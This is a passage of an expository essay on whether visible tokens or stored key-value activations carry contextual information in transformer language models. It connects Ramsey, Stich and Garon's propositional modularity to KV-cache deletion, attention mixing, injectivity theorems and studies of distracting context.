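# Visible Tokens or Key-Value Activations: What Carries Contextual Information in a Language Model

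## Propositional modularity and how a transformer reads text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Its context is the text available to it on any one occasion, including a developer's instructions, a user's documents and messages, and whatever the model has already written in the same run. To a human reader, the context is a list of sentences, and each sentence seems to contribute its own piece of information. Deleting a sentence would therefore seem to make the model answer as though it had never received that information.

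The transformer, the dominant design for language models, makes this less obvious. When it produces an answer, it works from numerical vectors that it computed and stored while processing the text, not from the written sentences themselves. The vectors for later words depend in part on earlier sentences. Either the visible text or the stored vectors could therefore carry the information in a context, and deleting a sentence may affect them differently. Whether the deletion changes only one proposition is partly an engineering question. Philosophers of mind asked a similar question about beliefs well before language models existed.

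### Losing one belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They argue that this practice carries a commitment about beliefs and other propositional attitudes (wanting, hoping or fearing that something is so). They call the commitment propositional modularity, and it has three tenets:

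- Beliefs are functionally discrete. A person can gain or lose one while the others stay as they were.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable. Each has a content, and the generalisations of everyday psychology run in terms of that content.
- Beliefs play a causal role. They help to produce other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

Ramsey and colleagues argue for discreteness with the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. This story makes perfect sense in everyday psychology. They grant that Henry could not have had the belief without other beliefs about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that learning where the keys are may lead him to further beliefs, for instance that they are not in his jacket. They claim only that, with the background beliefs in place, he can gain or lose this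 one belief on its own.

Egan (1995) qualifies this in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. In her version, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone and thereby also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. We ordinarily count these as separate beliefs, so strictly speaking he has lost several. Any attempt to remove a single proposition must likewise allow for the loss of what follows from it.

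Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and taken the morning train back. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. According to Ramsey and colleagues, the causal tenet means that everyday psychology assumes there is normally a fact about which belief Clouseau used, so one may have led him to the conclusion while the other played no part.

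Many older models of memory have the same structure. The example in the 1990 paper is a semantic network, a diagram in which each proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. One node stands for the proposition that cats have paws. Erasing a node and its links leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It also makes sense to ask which nodes a search activated, since a search can end without reaching the one about paws.

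As a contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge sixteen propositions such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. Every judgement drew on many of the network's connection strengths at once, and no part of the network stood for any one proposition. When they trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. They concluded that if networks of this kind, with widely distributed storage and hidden units that have no symbolic interpretation, turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory at the psychological level, then beliefs as everyday psychology conceives them do not exist. They took no position on whether such networks are the best account, and critics, including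 Egan, have disputed that distributed storage would imply the absence of beliefs.

### Text as a store, and what carries the content

The 1990 network stored its information in connection strengths that training had fixed. Ramsey and colleagues report the complaint that adding a fact to such a network takes retraining, whereas a person can simply tell Henry where the keys are. A language model's context removes this difficulty. If someone adds a sentence to the context stating that a parcel has left the warehouse, that information is available for the rest of the run without retraining.

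The context also looks much more like the semantic network than like the sixteen-proposition one. Another objection in the same paper uses a word processor as a comparison. The computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence without affecting any other. The text of a context is discrete in the same way, since a developer can delete a line without changing the remaining characters. A reader can state what each line means, and adding or removing a line often changes the model's answer. The text therefore seems to satisfy all three tenets, and more neatly than Henry's memory does.

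All of this describes the text as a string of characters, but the model's answer may depend on something other than that string. Philosophers distinguish a content from its vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries it. For example, a line of English, a line of Spanish, a database entry or a pattern of activity in a network could each carry the content that an order has shipped. Destroying one of these vehicles leaves the others in place.

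Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two conditions on which naturalistic theories of representation have converged. A vehicle must reliably carry information about what it represents (the information condition), and the system must use that information in later processing, so that altering the vehicle would change behaviour in an intelligible way (the use condition). These theories must also explain how a representation can be wrong, and they usually do so by appealing to the vehicle's function. A sentence in the context easily meets the information condition, since anyone can read it. Whether it meets the use condition is harder to settle, because that depends on which items the model draws on when it answers.

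### The shipped order

A customer-service case from Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gives the question a concrete form. Slightly simplified, the context has four parts, in this order:

1. a rule that only orders with the status "pending" can be cancelled;
2. the line "status: shipped";
3. some further text, such as general guidelines on tone and record-keeping;
4. the question whether the order can be cancelled.

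The correct answer is no. The status line is the source sentence, whose removal is at issue. If it had never been there, the context would not settle the question, because deleting "shipped" does not imply that the order is pending. (Li mostly changes the value of such a field instead of deleting it, so that the correct action switches between cancelling and refusing.) The guidelines in the third part are unrelated to the order's status, but they matter because the model processes them after the status line and before the question.

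### From tokens to stored keys and values

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One tokenizer might split "camembert" into "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. The model then passes the sequence through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to the residual stream at every position. Through these additions, a vector that began as the embedding of "shipped" or of a full stop comes to reflect its context.

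Most of the work in a layer falls to two components. A feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it is what allows the "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" to take up information from "class". Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, break attention into three steps:

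1. From the residual stream at each position, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions by taking dot products. It then scales the results and turns them into weights that add up to one.
3. The output at the position is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Roughly, the key determines how strongly a later position will draw on this one, and the value is what it will receive. For position *i*, with *q*, *k* and *v* for the three vectors and *d* for the length of a key, the weights and the output are

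$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

A layer runs several such operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values.

The condition *j* ≤ *i* in the formula is the causal mask. Most models that generate text are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model being trained to predict the next token could look that token up. For the shipped order, the vectors for the rule contain no information about the status because the rule comes first, but the vectors for the guidelines and the question can contain it.

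Such a trace could get into the guidelines through the stacking of layers. In the first layer, the key and value for a full stop at the end of a guideline depend only on the token and its position. Attention in that layer can then add information from the status line to the residual stream at the full stop. The second layer computes its key and value from the updated vector, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer below. In the higher layers, a position that attends to the full stop may therefore receive information that originated in the status line. This description does not establish how much of that information gets through or whether the model uses it.

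Attention as described so far ignores word order, so the model needs a separate way to mark position. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The values are not rotated, so an engineer can move a stored key to a new position by rotating it again, without recomputing the rest.

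After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. It doesn't need to reprocess the whole text each time, because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing any vector at an earlier position. Instead, it stores the keys and values of every position at every layer in the KV cache. The keys and values for one token make up one cache row. Queries aren't stored, because each is used only at its own position. The pass that processes the given text and fills the cache is called prefill. After prefill, the model computes queries for each new token, compares them with the stored keys to weight the stored values, and adds a row to the cache, without using the written prompt again.

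Systems that serve language models also reuse the cache between requests, which saves much computation when thousands of requests begin with the same long policy document. Li explains that the cache can be reused only up to the first difference between the two texts. If an order's status changes halfway through, the rows before the change remain valid (Li measured a difference of exactly 0.0), but every row after it is out of date. Developers therefore move changeable details to the end of the prompt, which is awkward when a detail occurs in several places. This gives a commercial as well as a philosophical reason to ask whether one could alter only the rows of the status line and keep the later states, meaning the rows computed after that line while it was visible.

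### Clean and fat-handed interventions

Testing whether one sentence carries one proposition requires a standard for what counts as changing only one thing. The philosopher James Woodward developed such a standard as part of a theory of causation, according to which, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other variables are held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions from Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock that an intervention on X with respect to Y must meet. Here, X is whether the model has the information that the order has shipped, Y is the model's answer, and the intervention is whatever someone does to remove the status line.

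- **The intervention alone settles X.** Whatever used to determine X must lose its hold. This fails if the model still has the information because it processed the line earlier.
- **The intervention does not act on Y by a route that bypasses X.** A drug trial fails here if the pill contains another active ingredient. A removal fails if the mere shortening of the text shifts the answer.
- **Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.** An experimenter who only ever removed the line closest to the question would be at risk, since closeness may matter whatever the line happens to state.
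- **Other causes of Y keep their values, unless they lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y.** The rule about pending orders has to survive, and so does anything the guidelines contribute by themselves.

The exception in the last condition accounts for Egan's point about Henry. If the model has already inferred from the status line that the order cannot be cancelled, that conclusion lies on the path and should disappear too. A clean intervention on a proposition therefore changes that proposition and alters anything else only through that proposition's effects.

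The opposite is a "fat-handed" intervention, which changes several variables when the experimenter meant to change one. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that interventions on thoughts and feelings are typically fat-handed. Psychologists can change a thought only indirectly, through verbal instructions or other stimuli, and no known instruction makes people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. Psychologists can also measure these variables only indirectly, so it is hard to find out afterwards what the manipulation did.

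Language models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can switch off chosen components of a network and observe the effect, which Millière and Buckner call the simplest kind of intervention. They can also overwrite any cache row and compare all the others before and after. The results can still be hard to interpret. An edit to three rows is fat-handed if those rows carry several contents at once, while an edit that changes three thousand rows may still be clean, provided every change is an effect of the missing proposition.

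### Ways to remove a sentence

At least five operations could count as removing the status line, and they leave the model in different states.

| Operation | Source sentence | Later states | Positions of later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Absent from text and cache | Computed afresh without it | Shift forward to close the gap |
| Masking | Rows still stored, but out of reach | Kept | Unchanged |
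| Compaction | Rows deleted from the cache | Kept, apart from the adjustment of position | Shift forward to close the gap |
| Neutral replacement | Other text stands in its place | Computed afresh with the new text | Unchanged if the token counts match |
| Instruction to ignore | Still in text and cache | Kept | Unchanged up to the instruction |

In recomputation, a developer deletes the status line and submits the prompt again. No later state is computed from the line, so its information is gone unless another sentence implies it. This makes recomputation the natural benchmark, and Li similarly uses a fresh prefill as the "oracle" against which to compare edits that take less computation. But recomputation changes more than the proposition. It also shortens the text, moves the rule closer to the question, and brings together two passages that the line had separated.

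Masking leaves the cache as prefill made it but blocks attention to the rows of the status line. The block has to come after prefill, so that the later states keep whatever information they took in while the line was visible. A block already in place during prefill would have kept that information out of the guidelines, and the result would resemble recomputation with a gap in the numbering. If the model answers as it does after recomputation, the later states were not supplying the information by themselves. If it still refuses to cancel because the order has shipped, information from the deleted line was also stored outside that line's rows. Li's nearest equivalent overwrites the field's own rows with rows for the new value and keeps everything after them. In Li's tests, the model's decision mostly stayed with the old value unless the model reasoned step by step before answering.

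Compaction goes further than masking by discarding the blocked rows and rotating the remaining keys to close the gap, without otherwise recomputing the remaining rows. Production systems also discard rows to save memory, using methods such as H2O and SnapKV, which evict the rows of tokens they score as unimportant. Unlike masking, compaction also changes the distances between tokens, so an experimenter who finds a different answer has to work out whether the missing rows or the new distances produced it.

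Neutral replacement swaps the status line for another sentence, ideally with the same number of tokens, and then recomputes. This keeps length and distance constant, which fixes one weakness of plain deletion. But neutral text is hard to find. "Status: not recorded" conveys something about the order, and a remark about the office carpet is so out of place in a cancellation policy that it could influence the answer.

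An instruction to ignore the status line is the only operation in the list that works purely by adding text, and it is the closest to the verbal manipulations that Eronen and Bringmann describe. The information remains in the cache throughout, and the instruction works only if the model follows it. The instruction adds a new proposition, that the earlier line should be disregarded. Li's appended correction works the same way, but it also supplies a new value. It states at the end of the prompt that a field has changed and that the new value overrides any earlier one.

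## What the transformer's design settles on its own

Some effects of removing a sentence follow from how a transformer computes, so no experiment is needed to find them. The same design has led to two opposing arguments. One is that the tokens must carry the contextual information, because a model can rebuild all its keys and values from them. The other is that separate sentences exist only in the input and output text, because attention mixes them from the second layer on. The premises of both arguments are largely correct, but it is easy to conclude too much from them.

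### The tokens as the only carrier of state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement of the token view in *State over Tokens*, which is about the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, so anything that has to last longer than ten seconds must go on the board.

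Formally, they treat the model as a function *M* that takes the whole token sequence *S* and returns one more token, which the system appends:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k).$$

The starting sequence is the user's input, so the formula covers a customer-service prompt as well as the model's own reasoning. Each step takes only the current sequence as input, so Levy and colleagues call the tokens the "sole carrier" of state between steps. They argue that the KV cache saves computation but adds no information, because recomputing the keys and values from the same tokens would give the same result.

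This argument supports using recomputation as the benchmark, except for text that the model wrote while the status line was visible. If the model has already written "the parcel is on its way", that sentence is part of the sequence and remains after the status line is deleted.

Tokens could be the only carriers of state without each sentence carrying the proposition a reader finds in it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42). The procedure could add ten to each number before writing it down and subtract ten when reading it back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and erasing the 15 would remove the number 5. Levy and colleagues expect the codes in real models to be far more intricate, but they also suggest that training on natural language may favour uses close to ordinary meaning.

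### Running a model without its cache

Levy and colleagues infer from the design that a model gives the same output with and without its cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model generated 30 tokens twice, once using its cache as normal and once processing the whole sequence from scratch for every new token. To avoid randomness, the system always picked the most probable next token. For each model, both runs produced the same 30 tokens, and the run without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

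Qasim and colleagues argue that the residual stream, not the tokens, carries contextual information. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream by fixed operations. When they recorded the residual stream and repeated those operations, the results matched the cached keys and values bit for bit in every layer with full attention. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers let each token attend only to a window of recent text. In those layers the values matched but the keys did not, because the layers count positions from the start of the window. They also derive that the residual stream at any one layer, taken over all positions, determines the model's output, and conclude from this that it is the only state that carries information.

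That derivation covers the bottom of the model, where the residual stream consists only of token embeddings. There, saying that the residual stream determines the output is the same as saying that the tokens do. The stored keys and values, together with the newest token, also determine the output, as every ordinary cached run shows. When each stage of a computation determines the next, every stage is sufficient to determine the output, so sufficiency can't show which one carries the contextual information.

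The experiment removed only the storage of keys and values between steps. In the runs without a cache, each model recomputed them at every step, and attention used them exactly as before.

In another test in the same paper, Qasim and colleagues separated the text from the activations. They ran the smallest model on a question about which language people speak in France, but at one layer they replaced its residual stream with the one from a run on "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra", whichever of its 30 layers they chose. This result is nearly inevitable, because the computation after the swap is the same as in the Australian run, but it shows that within a step, the text affects the answer only through the activations that the model computes from it.

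Cached and uncached runs are equivalent only in exact arithmetic. Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two kinds of run on school mathematics problems in three models. The outputs diverged with 16-bit numbers, even when the system always chose the most probable token, but no tokens changed with 32-bit numbers. Qasim and colleagues saw no divergence over 30 tokens with a different 16-bit format and different hardware, so the effect seems to depend on the set-up.

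A similar problem arises on busy servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests a server handles together changes the sequence of additions, and engineers can prevent this by fixing the sequence. The tokens therefore determine the activations only for a given way of doing the arithmetic. This rounding gives a model no extra facts about an order, but anyone who compares a masked cache with recomputation needs a control run to measure the effect of rounding alone.

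### From the activations back to the text

The dependence also runs in the other direction, in that the activations identify the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the map from prompts to hidden states (the vectors of the residual stream) is injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same vector at their last token. In symbols, for prompts *s* and *s′* and a model with trained parameters *θ*,

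$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

with probability one, where *r* is the final vector at the last token. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Every component of the model is a very smooth function of the parameters (real-analytic, in mathematical terms). The squared distance between the vectors for *s* and *s′* is therefore such a function too.
2. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
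3. It is not zero everywhere. One can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token on which the two prompts differ, which gives the two prompts different vectors.
4. Training starts from random parameters, and a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot push them into the thin set.

The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which someone has deliberately given two tokens the same embedding. But when Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a match.

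They also turned the theorem into a recovery algorithm, SipIt, which needs the hidden states at every position of one layer. Because of the causal mask, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt tries candidate tokens there until one reproduces the stored vector, then keeps that token and repeats the search at each following position. For a text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, it needs at most *T* × *V* trials, and a search guided by gradients usually needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour for trying candidates at random. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the general problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute.

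The theorem has a direct consequence for masking. The text from the beginning of the context up to any word of the guidelines counts as a prompt in its own right. The hidden state at every guideline token will therefore almost surely differ between a context with "status: shipped" and the same context with "status: pending". Someone who knew the rest of the text could put each possible status into the gap, run the model, and see which one reproduced the stored vector. Blocking the status line's own rows would not prevent this. (The cache contains keys and values and not the hidden states themselves, but Nikolaou and colleagues list a leaked cache among the situations in which an attacker could use SipIt.)

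"Different" can mean different by a very small amount, and the proof doesn't show how much of the status line gets through a trained model, because step 3 needs only one setting of the parameters that passes the token on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise reports no collisions in models of the Llama 3 and Qwen families, but it also reports that the separation between the closest prompts can shrink substantially with longer contexts and when engineers round the activations to 8 or 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the distances in GPT-2 Small leveled off with length. They also found no collisions after rounding, but they rounded the parameters rather than the activations.

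Even a large difference would not establish that the model uses the information. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls cached hidden states a functionally lossless copy of the input, but leaves open how the recoverable signal relates to what the model uses to make predictions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output, the list of probabilities for the next token, which would also identify the whole prompt. But the model produces that list at the end of the step, so the list can't be where it got the information that the order had shipped. Identifying the prompt meets the information condition that Millière and Buckner describe, but doesn't show that their use condition is met.

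### Mixing from the second layer on

The case against discreteness beneath the text begins with how a layer fills its cache rows. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at position *i* on entering layer *ℓ*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

$$k_i^{(\ell)} = R_i\, W_K^{(\ell)} x_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad v_i^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)} x_i^{(\ell)},$$

where the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ come from training and $R_i$ is the rotation for position *i*.

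The first layer computes a token's keys and values from $x_i^{(1)}$, the token's embedding, so they don't depend on earlier text. The input to every later layer, starting with $x_i^{(2)}$, includes attention output, so the keys and values there can reflect everything that came before. This applies to 31 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers.

A small example with single numbers in place of vectors shows what this means for deletion. Suppose that, in the first layer, a full stop in the guidelines attends to three positions: the word "shipped", some other word, and itself. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the values are 2, −1 and 0. The output at the full stop is

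$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

Now a developer deletes "shipped" and recomputes. The two remaining weights must again add up to one, so they become 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is −0.6. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, give the general formula, which they use to find rows that a system can discard at little cost. If *o* is the old output and the deleted token had weight *a* and value *v*, the new output is

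$$o' = \frac{o - a v}{1 - a} = \frac{0.7 - 0.5 \times 2}{1 - 0.5} = -0.6.$$

The output changes by $\frac{a}{1-a}(v - o)$, which here is 1.3. Removing a token therefore matters only if it received noticeable weight and its value differed from the existing output. The formula assumes the other rows stay the same. They do in the first layer, so removing a row there has the same effect as recomputing. In higher layers, recomputing would also change the other rows.

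Suppose instead that the developer leaves the text alone during prefill and removes the row for "shipped" afterwards. By then the model has added 0.7 to the residual stream at the full stop and computed the full stop's second-layer key and value from the result. Removing the row for "shipped" doesn't change that key or value. When the model reaches the question about cancelling the order, its first layer can't attend to "shipped", just as it couldn't after recomputation. But its second layer can still attend to the full stop, whose key and value reflect 0.7 instead of the −0.6 that recomputation would have produced. The model therefore answers from a cache that still partly reflects the status line.

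### What limits the mixing

The transformer's design does not determine how much mixing takes place, and trained models appear to limit it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examine one way this happens. Many attention heads send most of their weight to the first token of the context, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Such a token is called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 46 per cent of heads gave the first token more than 0.8 of their weight on average. The share was 73 per cent at 70 billion parameters and 78 per cent at 405 billion. They argue that sinks keep large models from mixing so much that the vectors at different positions become nearly alike.

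A sink has this effect because its values are small, so a head that attends mostly to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. In the example above, suppose that a first token with value 0 takes 0.8 of the weight, and the three other positions share the remaining 0.2 in the same proportions as before. The output at the full stop falls from 0.7 to 0.14. Deleting "shipped" then changes it to about −0.07, a shift of 0.21, compared with 1.3 without the sink. Deleting the sink instead returns the output to 0.7.

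Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. The change spread much further when they left out the marker at the beginning of the text. They also derived an upper bound on how strongly one token can affect the final vector at another position. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path through the layers between the two positions, then add up the results for all the paths. Weights close to zero therefore keep the influence small, but a long text has a very large number of paths to add up.

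Averages over heads can also hide strong transfers of information. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that normally attends to the first token but switches sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. A head that responded to order statuses in the same way could attend to the first token through most of a policy document and still copy "shipped" into a later position. Attention sinks slow the general spread of information, but a particular item can still get through.

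Changes to the design can limit mixing in a different way. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models whose upper layers compute values from the token's embedding alone, so those values contain no context. In a twelve-layer model, making this change in the last four layers slightly improved predictions on unseen text, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte (lower is better). Reusing the first layer's values in all twelve layers made predictions worse, at 0.872. A larger model, with 780 million parameters and context-free values in the last third of its layers, also did better than its standard counterpart. In such a model, replacing "shipped" with "pending" would leave the guidelines' upper-layer values unchanged, although their keys could still change. These results show that a transformer can perform well without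 mixing context into every layer's values, but they don't establish that ordinary models leave context out of their upper layers, because He and colleagues trained these models with the change in place.

Bilal and colleagues note that in two recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, only a minority of layers keep a cache that grows with the text. These models therefore don't store one row per token at every layer, which makes removing a sentence's rows less well defined.

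### Determination, reading and separability

Discussions of tokens and activations often run together three claims:

- Determination: the tokens determine the activations.
- Reading: the activations are what the model's next step reads.
- Inseparability: the activations have no separable parts, so nobody could remove one sentence's contribution and leave the rest.

Determination and reading are both true in an ordinary run. Levy and colleagues emphasise determination when they call the tokens the sole carrier. The "Canberra" test illustrates reading. The argument that discreteness exists only in the text depends on inseparability, which doesn't follow from either of the other two.

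Even when tokens determine a transformer's activations and attention reads the keys and values, the cached information from different sentences can be separable. In a single-layer transformer, both conditions hold, but each cache row depends on only one token. An engineer could therefore remove one sentence's rows, adjust the positions of the rest, and get the same answer as from recomputing the cache without that sentence.

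Adding layers mixes information from different words, but their contributions can still be separable. If each value in the earlier example has two components instead of one, "shipped" could have the value (2, 0), the other word (0, −1) and the full stop (0, 0). With the same weights, the output at the full stop is (1, −0.3). This vector depends on both words, but the contribution from "shipped" is entirely in the first component, so setting that component to zero removes that contribution and leaves the other word's unchanged. The result is (0, −0.3), whereas recomputing without "shipped" would give (0, −0.6), because the weight on "shipped" would go to the remaining positions.

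In the example with only one component, the output was 0.7, and we can't tell from that number which part came from which word. The residual stream of a real model, Gemma 3 4B, has 2,560 components at each position, enough for many contributions to lie in different directions. The transformer's design doesn't determine whether training actually keeps the contributions of different sentences apart. That is an empirical question, which studies of reading out and storing propositions address.

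The text determines the cache only while all the text that produced it is still there. Suppose two contexts differ only in that one has "status: shipped" and the other "status: pending", and the status line's rows are removed from both caches after prefill. The remaining text is then identical, but the hidden states from which the model computed the later rows almost surely differ, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. The remaining text therefore can't determine what the model will read next, and the formula of Levy and colleagues no longer describes the run. In their whiteboard analogy, the person in the room would also keep a notebook, and would always write the same entries from the same board. The notebook only saves time while the board is intact, but once someone wipes off a line, it may contain information that is no longer on the board.

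The same condition fails when someone changes the activations directly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, study steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream to alter a model's behaviour. They prove that almost surely no prompt could have produced the resulting activations. The number of possible prompts is limited, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered vector almost never lands on one. Even a vector designed to hit such a point at one position will miss at the next. When Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on steered activations, it found no matching text. Their proofs concern added vectors, not missing rows, so they leave open whether some prompt could reproduce a masked cache's later states without the status line, though the text that remains after the deletion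 almost surely does not.

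## Experiments that add or remove sentences

The most direct way to find out what a sentence contributes to a model's answer is to run the model with and without that sentence. The model processes each version of the text from the beginning, so the visible text and the stored activations change together. A different answer can show that the sentence had an effect, but not whether the text or the activations carried the information. Further runs can show whether the effect depends on the rest of the context.

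### Adding irrelevant sentences

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt often changes a model's answer, so a sentence can affect the answer through more than what it states. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding irrelevant information to primary-school arithmetic problems sharply reduced performance. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did telling the model to ignore irrelevant information.

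Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems from graphs of reasoning steps so they could control exactly where each distractor appeared. The distractors affected both the steps that models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. What a distractor states can explain why a model uses an irrelevant quantity, but it less easily explains errors in the arithmetic itself.

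Irrelevant text still affects later models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven datasets in *Lost in the Noise*. They gave each model every question in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They removed examples in which the added text might have helped. The average scores for four of the models were as follows.

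| Model | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

These averages are harmonic means, which fall steeply when any one score is close to zero. Much of the last model's 81 per cent drop with hard negatives comes from a single test of tool use, on which its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its eleven scores still falls by 45 per cent, from 48.5 to 26.8.

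The effect also depends on the type of task. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on problems from a mathematics competition, but from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents. A passage that resembles the question may contain a competing answer, and a model that gives that answer has responded to the passage's content. Random documents therefore test the effect of irrelevant text better. With random documents, the model's score fell from 87.3 to 85.0 on MuSiQue, but from 84.4 to 72.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

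Irrelevant text can also change how much reasoning a model writes. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares models on the same problems with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front, and reports that models write shorter reasoning after such text. Deleting an irrelevant passage may therefore change the answer simply because the model then reasons for longer. In Woodward's terms, the deletion would then affect the answer by a route that bypasses the proposition.

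A sentence can help a model complete a prompt correctly even if it doesn't contain the answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian came first, the top continuations became "Spanish", "Spain" and the first piece of "Castilian". The added sentence states nothing about Argentina, but it indicates that the prompt is about literal languages. Deleting it would remove both a fact about Russia and a clue to the meaning of the next sentence. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the model's score for the correct answer, except in the version trained to follow instructions.

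### Scoring sentences by deletion

Leave-one-out scoring measures each sentence's effect on a model's answer by deleting the sentences one at a time and recording how far the probability of the original answer falls. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sentences that cause an answer from those that merely support it. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" supports the answer "Paris", but deleting it may not change that answer's probability if the model learned the fact in training.

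Leave-one-out scoring takes one run of the model per sentence, which may mean hundreds of runs for a Wikipedia article. *AttriBoT* (2024) examines ways to approximate the scores with less computation, including using a smaller model as a stand-in. The smaller the stand-in, the less its scores matched those of the target model, so a sentence's contribution depends partly on which model is used.

ContextCite instead deletes many sentences at once. For a context of *d* sentences, let *v<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if sentence *j* stays and 0 if it goes, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability that the model gives its original answer to the shortened context. The method then fits a linear approximation, the surrogate model:

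$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j .$$

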